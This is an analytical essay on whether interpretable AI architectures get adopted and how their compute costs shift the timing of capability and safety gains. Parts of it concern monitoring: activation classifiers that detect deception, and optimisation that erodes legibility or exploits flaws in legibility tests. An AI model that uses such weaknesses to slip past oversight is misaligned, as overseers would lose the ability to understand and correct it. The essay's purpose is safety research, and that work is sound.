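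The same study would have been a poor guide to mixtures of experts, a design that later became standard. It gave the Switch Transformer a slope of only 0.23, which suggests that the design would fall behind. But the second-largest Switch model had a loss of 1.56, compared with 1.61 for an ordinary transformer that used 50% more computation. The largest Switch model did worse than the second-largest, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled it badly. Leaving it out and fitting a line to the four smaller sizes raises the slope to about 0.50.

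Small tests can also miss gains that appear only in large models. Kimi's researchers reported benefits from a design called AttnRes in a large mixture of experts, but it lowered the average score by 6 points in the Tencent study. Loss can understate how much a change hurts performance. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the score by 16 points. Tensor transformers also remove softmax from attention, and Riggs compared them by loss, so they need testing on tasks.

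About 30% of the changes in the Google and Tencent studies looked helpful at first, but only one of the 19 newer changes passed both stricter tests. Researchers had proposed most of the changes to improve performance or efficiency. A constraint chosen for legibility should be less likely to help, unless there is a specific reason to think it will.

Very large gains are rarer still. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the 2012–2023 efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. The move from the LSTM to the transformer was by far the larger. The other was a better balance between model size and training data, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. All the remaining changes they counted, including mixtures of experts, contributed a factor of about 2.6 in total.

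The gains from different changes to a model can also overlap. In one set of small experiments, multiplying the compute savings from each change predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the model that combined them achieved a 7.9-fold saving. An interpretable design that saves compute on its own may therefore save less in a model that already has other improvements.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the kind of extrapolation behind the LSTM estimate heroic, and argues that better data explains much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

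Patel and Han argue that architecture contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits. An interpretable design could be adopted for the same reason if it made training more reliable, but none of the cases above has shown this.

These base rates also depend on what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have favoured algorithms that work well at large scale because they were scaling up compute. If so, they had little reason to look for designs that work best with a fixed amount of compute. Slower growth in compute might make developers more likely to adopt such designs, including some interpretable ones.

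### The hardware lottery

Whether an idea succeeds also depends on which chips exist at the time. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Progress sped up after people repurposed graphics chips to do this. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

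Capsule networks may have lost out because they didn't suit the available hardware. Their designers wanted them to handle rotated objects, and the way parts form wholes, better than convolutional networks do. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nobody knows how good they would have become on more suitable chips.

Successful ideas tend to gain further advantage. In 2020, Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for models that already have customers. Hooker still predicted that the next few generations of chips or software would correct the bias against scattered zeros.

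That has not happened on mainstream GPUs. *HASTE* (2026) still describes scattered sparsity as inefficient and notes that many training methods only simulate it by masking a dense matrix. Software is making some progress. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a compressed storage format for moderately sparse matrices, though the format is for running models, not training them.

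Nvidia's Rubin chip mostly helps designs that are already widely adopted. It moves expert weights more efficiently in mixture-of-experts models, and it has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, which speeds up text generation. Nvidia promotes structured sparsity for both training and inference, according to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips 2026, but its technical post doesn't mention support for scattered zeros in the weights.

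The Rubin chip supports sparse attention. After computing how well a token matches earlier ones, it can keep at most two of every four scores. In a text of 10,000 tokens, that could still leave 5,000 for a person to examine, so this kind of sparsity makes attention faster without making it much easier to read.

Current hardware only partly explains why weight-sparse transformers haven't been adopted. Gao and colleagues expect scattered weights to be slower than dense ones even on a chip designed for them. Even if a chip removed the entire sixteenfold hardware disadvantage, these models would still need about 6 to 60 times as much compute as dense models, and better training methods would have to reduce that gap.

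Researchers could also adapt the sparsity to the chip. *HASTE* lets groups of outputs share the same few inputs while keeping separate weights, so the chip can load those inputs once and reuse them. Each output still has few connections, which might preserve some legibility. However, the method is for classifiers with very many possible labels, and its effect on a language model's circuits is unknown.

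The hardware lottery explains even less about whether developers adopted SoLU and bilinear layers. Both run well on existing chips, and a new chip would not give developers a stronger reason to use them.

### Why the comparison may be biased

Researchers are more likely to publish designs that work, and the people who invent an interpretable model usually run the comparison themselves. Narang and colleagues found that many of the helpful changes came from the same software they used for their tests, and those changes might not have worked as well if reimplemented elsewhere. The designers of SoLU and Steerling's concept layer also reported almost no loss of performance from their own designs, and independent tests could well find larger losses. Poor tuning of unfamiliar designs, however, biases the comparison against them.

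Leading developers publish little about their architectures, so the table relies on open-weight models, company statements and press reports. A developer that adopted a legible design for safety would have good reason to announce it, but might keep it secret if it was also cheaper, to stay ahead of competitors. The table could therefore omit legible designs that also save money. A large and lasting secret advantage is less likely, however, because the developers of strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3 would also have to remain unaware of the design.

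The most serious problem is that improving a design's performance can destroy the property that made it readable. If researchers try ten versions of a constrained layer and keep the one with the lowest loss, they will tend to choose one that lets the model bypass the constraint. SoLU's normalisation and Steerling's residual both seem to have improved performance in this way. So if a paper reports that a constraint doesn't reduce performance, the constraint may no longer be restricting the model much.

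Researchers can check for this by measuring the legibility of the final version at the largest size, with a test they didn't use to choose the design. MoE-X is more encouraging than SoLU in this respect because its neurons became clearer without a higher loss on chess. But that result comes from a small model, and nobody has shown that it would survive a frontier developer's tuning.

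## What adoption would do to the timing of safety and capability

If an interpretable architecture also saves compute, developers will reach a given level of capability sooner, and safety researchers will have less time to prepare for it. The amount of time lost depends on how much compute the architecture saves and how fast AI is already advancing.

### Converting compute into time

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. If it grows by a factor of G each year, a design with a compute multiplier of m shifts capabilities by

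t = ln(m) / ln(G) years

If an interpretable architecture changes the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of m, adopting it shifts that capability's arrival by the time effective compute takes to grow by a factor of m. The capability arrives earlier if the design needs less compute and later if it needs more. If effective compute grows tenfold a year (G = 10), a design that halves the compute needed brings capabilities forward by 3.6 months. A design that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, as weight-sparse transformers do, delays them by two to three years.

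Ten is probably too low for G. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. For software, which includes both algorithms and data, the researcher Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Together these give a G of about 50, with a range of 10 to 250. The table shows the shift in months:

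| Compute multiplier | Example | G = 10 | G = 50 | G = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | looping half the layers twice (upper estimate) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2× | | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 7× | OLMoE's mixture of experts (upper estimate) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 100× | weight sparsity (lower estimate) | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| 1,000× | weight sparsity (upper estimate) | 36 | 21 | 15 |

Some estimates of software progress are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about 3-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year for algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. These figures would make G about 15 or 8, and a twofold saving would be worth three or four months, respectively. The formula uses the logarithm of G, so even large errors in G change the answer only a little.

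Progress may also have sped up. METR, an independent evaluator, studied AI research at Anthropic in 2026 and found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (summarised in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Doubling the pace doubles ln(G) and halves every figure in the table, so a twofold saving would be worth about a month.

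OpenAI's loss data offer another way to estimate how long a constraint would delay capability. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A constraint that raised this loss by 0.01 would have set OpenAI back by five and a half months at the old rate and about three weeks at the new one. These rates can't be used to convert losses measured on other text.

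Neither rate is safe to forecast from. Under the loss formula in the introduction, a sevenfold faster decline means that ln(G) is about seven times larger, if the exponent and the reducible loss stay roughly the same. If G is 50 now, it was about 1.7 before, which is far less than the growth in training compute alone. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have stalled for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

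The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate of progress partly reflects catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the sample of code was small.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only a design's effect on training efficiency, and much recent progress came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these scores are on Epoch AI's index, which has recently risen by 14 points a year, the difference equals about 19 months of progress. A constraint that left pretraining loss unchanged but made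 reinforcement learning less effective could therefore cause a long delay that loss comparisons would not reveal.

The multiplier can also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. With G = 50, the first multiplier corresponds to nine days and the second to more than four months.

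A compute saving also adds less than its full amount to progress, because G already includes the savings that developers find every year. An interpretable design might replace or overlap with another improvement they would have adopted. And the formula ignores the cost of running a model, which matters a great deal for weight-sparse transformers.

Most importantly, the formula doesn't measure any benefit to safety. Suppose that researchers need T years to learn to control a certain kind of model, and that a legible design shortens this by a fraction s. If the design also brings the model forward by t years, the researchers come out ahead when

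s·T > t

With T = 5 years, a twofold compute saving and G = 50, legibility has to speed up their work by only about 3.5%, but a design that loses its legibility in the largest models would not achieve even that.

### Four possible outcomes

If a design constraint saves compute and keeps the model legible, the capability gain comes shortly before the safety gain. The developer benefits as soon as training ends, while safety researchers still have to learn how to read the model. Every developer would want the design, so the most capable models, where legibility matters most, would be legible too. None of the eight cases fully met both conditions. Written reasoning came closest, but its legibility is declining.

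If a constraint saves compute but loses its legibility, it advances capability without improving safety. It could reduce safety if the design replaces something more readable, as looping might. With G = 50, the estimated saving from looping half the layers twice is worth between one and three weeks. That wouldn't justify giving up readable reasoning, although two loops alone don't require anyone to give it up. A single developer might still think the trade worthwhile, because it would gain the weeks itself while everyone would share the risk.

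If an interpretability constraint is expensive and developers use it only where the law or customers require it, the safety benefits come first, but only in limited areas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions assessments in which the law requires explainable decisions. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of interpretability findings because nobody can certify that the findings are valid. A model that needs three times the compute to reach the same capability would be only about three and a half months behind the frontier, a delay many hospitals could accept. But the most capable general-purpose models would be no easier to understand.

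An agreement between developers could extend such a requirement to the frontier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A legible design that needed three times the compute could then still be worth adopting. If it let a developer meet the standard six months earlier, the developer would gain about two and a half months overall. A design that saved compute would bring developers to the limit sooner, but they still could not cross it until they met the standard.

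Lorica notes that Anthropic sees two problems with limits on pretraining. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is hard to align, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. A limit based only on loss would therefore not guarantee that safety came first.

If a constraint makes models less efficient and nobody adopts it, capabilities arrive when they would have anyway. Safety may still benefit a little, because researchers can test their methods on constrained models, as they have done with sparse transformers. Such work could speed up capabilities mainly through publications.

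### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this risk in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They argued that there was no general answer, and that the decision to publish should depend mainly on how easily a finding would advance alignment compared with capabilities. They were particularly concerned about basic findings on how networks work, which can suggest many new ways to improve them. A comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* recalls that concern about H3 was one reason they wrote the piece.

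Some commenters expected the capability uses to dominate. One argued that improving models had proved easier than understanding them, and that far more people had the incentive to do it. Optimists and critics also disagreed about whether better understanding would make AI development as a whole more legible. Optimists thought developers would move towards models they could understand. Critics replied that someone could build a powerful system out of well-understood parts and still not understand the system. One compromise was to share sensitive findings only within trusted groups.

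One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* was less worried and thought that secrecy needed a specific reason, like the one physicists had for withholding research on materials for nuclear reactors. On this view, interpretability is not especially likely to advance capabilities, so publishing it doesn't require general caution.

Potts counts the practical gains in the field's favour. He wants researchers to actively look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. Someone worried about capability outpacing safety would see the same gains as evidence of harm.

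The claim that interpretability is not especially likely to advance capabilities is weaker now that designs descended from H3 are used in models as large as Kimi K3. But the gains traceable to interpretability still look small. Under the loss assumptions used earlier, the H3 hybrid's lead over the Gated State Spaces hybrid was worth about 10% of the compute, or nine days of progress with G = 50.

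Interpretability also seems to affect a fairly small part of AI progress. Patel and Han attribute more of the recent gains in pretraining to data than to model design. If Gundlach's 1.6-fold annual gain is about right, and interpretability accounted for a tenth of it on a logarithmic scale, each year of such research would make capabilities arrive four or five days sooner. This could be an underestimate, because small experiments don't reveal ideas that help only at large scale.

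The commenter who said that improving models is easier than understanding them has been largely right, as the spread of SwiGLU shows. But this weakens the case for keeping interpretability research secret, because if developers can make progress without understanding their models, withholding the research won't slow them down much.

Secrecy has drawbacks for safety too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions may have been a reasonable precaution, but they left outsiders unable to check much of the reasoning behind an important conclusion about risk.

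OpenAI made the opposite choice and disclosed its loss data. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve four days later. Both companies disclosed measurements of progress, not interpretability findings, but the trade-off was the same.

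The case for publishing is stronger for interpretable architectures than for interpretability research in general, because other companies can't use a design to make their models safer if they don't know about it. A design that needs a lot of compute also gives competitors little reason to adopt it for capability. The riskiest result to publish is a large reduction in compute from a design whose legibility nobody has tested at scale. Researchers who found such a design could test its legibility before announcing that it uses less compute.

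### When AI systems search for architectures

AI systems are taking over more of the work of improving AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks this could lead to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast to double the company's overall pace, although the figure is very uncertain.

More research labour doesn't translate fully into progress, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

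software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably also increased its experiment compute, in which case AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not the 80% METR estimated.

An automated search will find designs that do well on whatever it measures. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to training data are the kind that automated researchers could simply test. A design's effect on pretraining loss is just as easy to test. Checking whether people can understand a model takes longer, and existing measures of legibility are less reliable.

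Even a mild tradeoff between performance and legibility becomes more serious when a search covers many designs. Suppose both are normally distributed across candidate designs, with a correlation of −0.3. On average, the best performer out of 10 designs will be 0.46 standard deviations less legible than a typical design, and the best out of 1,000 will be 0.97 standard deviations less legible. This happens even if the search ignores legibility rather than selecting against it.

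Developers could include legibility in the score that the search optimizes. If testing legibility added 20% to the compute for each experiment, a fixed compute budget would allow a sixth fewer experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, that would slow progress by only about 8%. The greater difficulty is that the search would exploit flaws in the legibility test, such as examining only a neuron's strongest activations. Developers would therefore need a separate test that the search doesn't use.

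Automation could also help interpretable designs, because AI systems could cheaply give them more of the tuning that ordinary transformers have already had. This might be enough to bring a design that needs three times the compute down to a level a developer would accept, but it is unlikely to be enough for one that needs hundreds of times the compute.

Faster research also changes how much a delay matters. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as fast but their compute stays fixed, the same formula implies that they can do in two months what used to take seven. Losing two months then harms safety more than before, unless capability research has sped up less than safety research. Much depends on whether developers give safety researchers a fair share of the AI labour and compute.

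### If post hoc methods become good enough

Better post hoc methods could remove the need for constraints, perhaps without explaining a model completely. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer models fully towards a more pragmatic programme, which judges methods by how much they help with concrete safety problems. If a simple classifier trained on a model's activations can detect deception reliably, it matters little for that purpose that most of the model's neurons remain unexplained. This approach makes interpretable architectures less attractive, because their main advantage is a more complete view of the computation.

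Post hoc findings are hard to verify. Lan and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study showed that each was partly right, and that differences in method made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative reviewing to develop common guidelines. Interpretable architectures don't avoid this problem entirely, as Drori's unfaithful circuits show, but their constraints can guarantee some facts about a model that post hoc methods can only estimate.

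Post hoc analysis also takes time, since it can begin only once a model exists and researchers may have to repeat much of it for each new one. With G = 50, a design that needs three times the compute delays a model by about three and a half months. If post hoc methods take longer than that to provide the same understanding, and the developer waits for the results before release, the constrained model would be ready sooner. Faster AI progress shortens the constraint's delay, but it shortens post hoc analysis only if that work speeds up too. That may well happen, since AI systems already write and test descriptions of neurons. However, developers under competitive pressure may not wait for the results.
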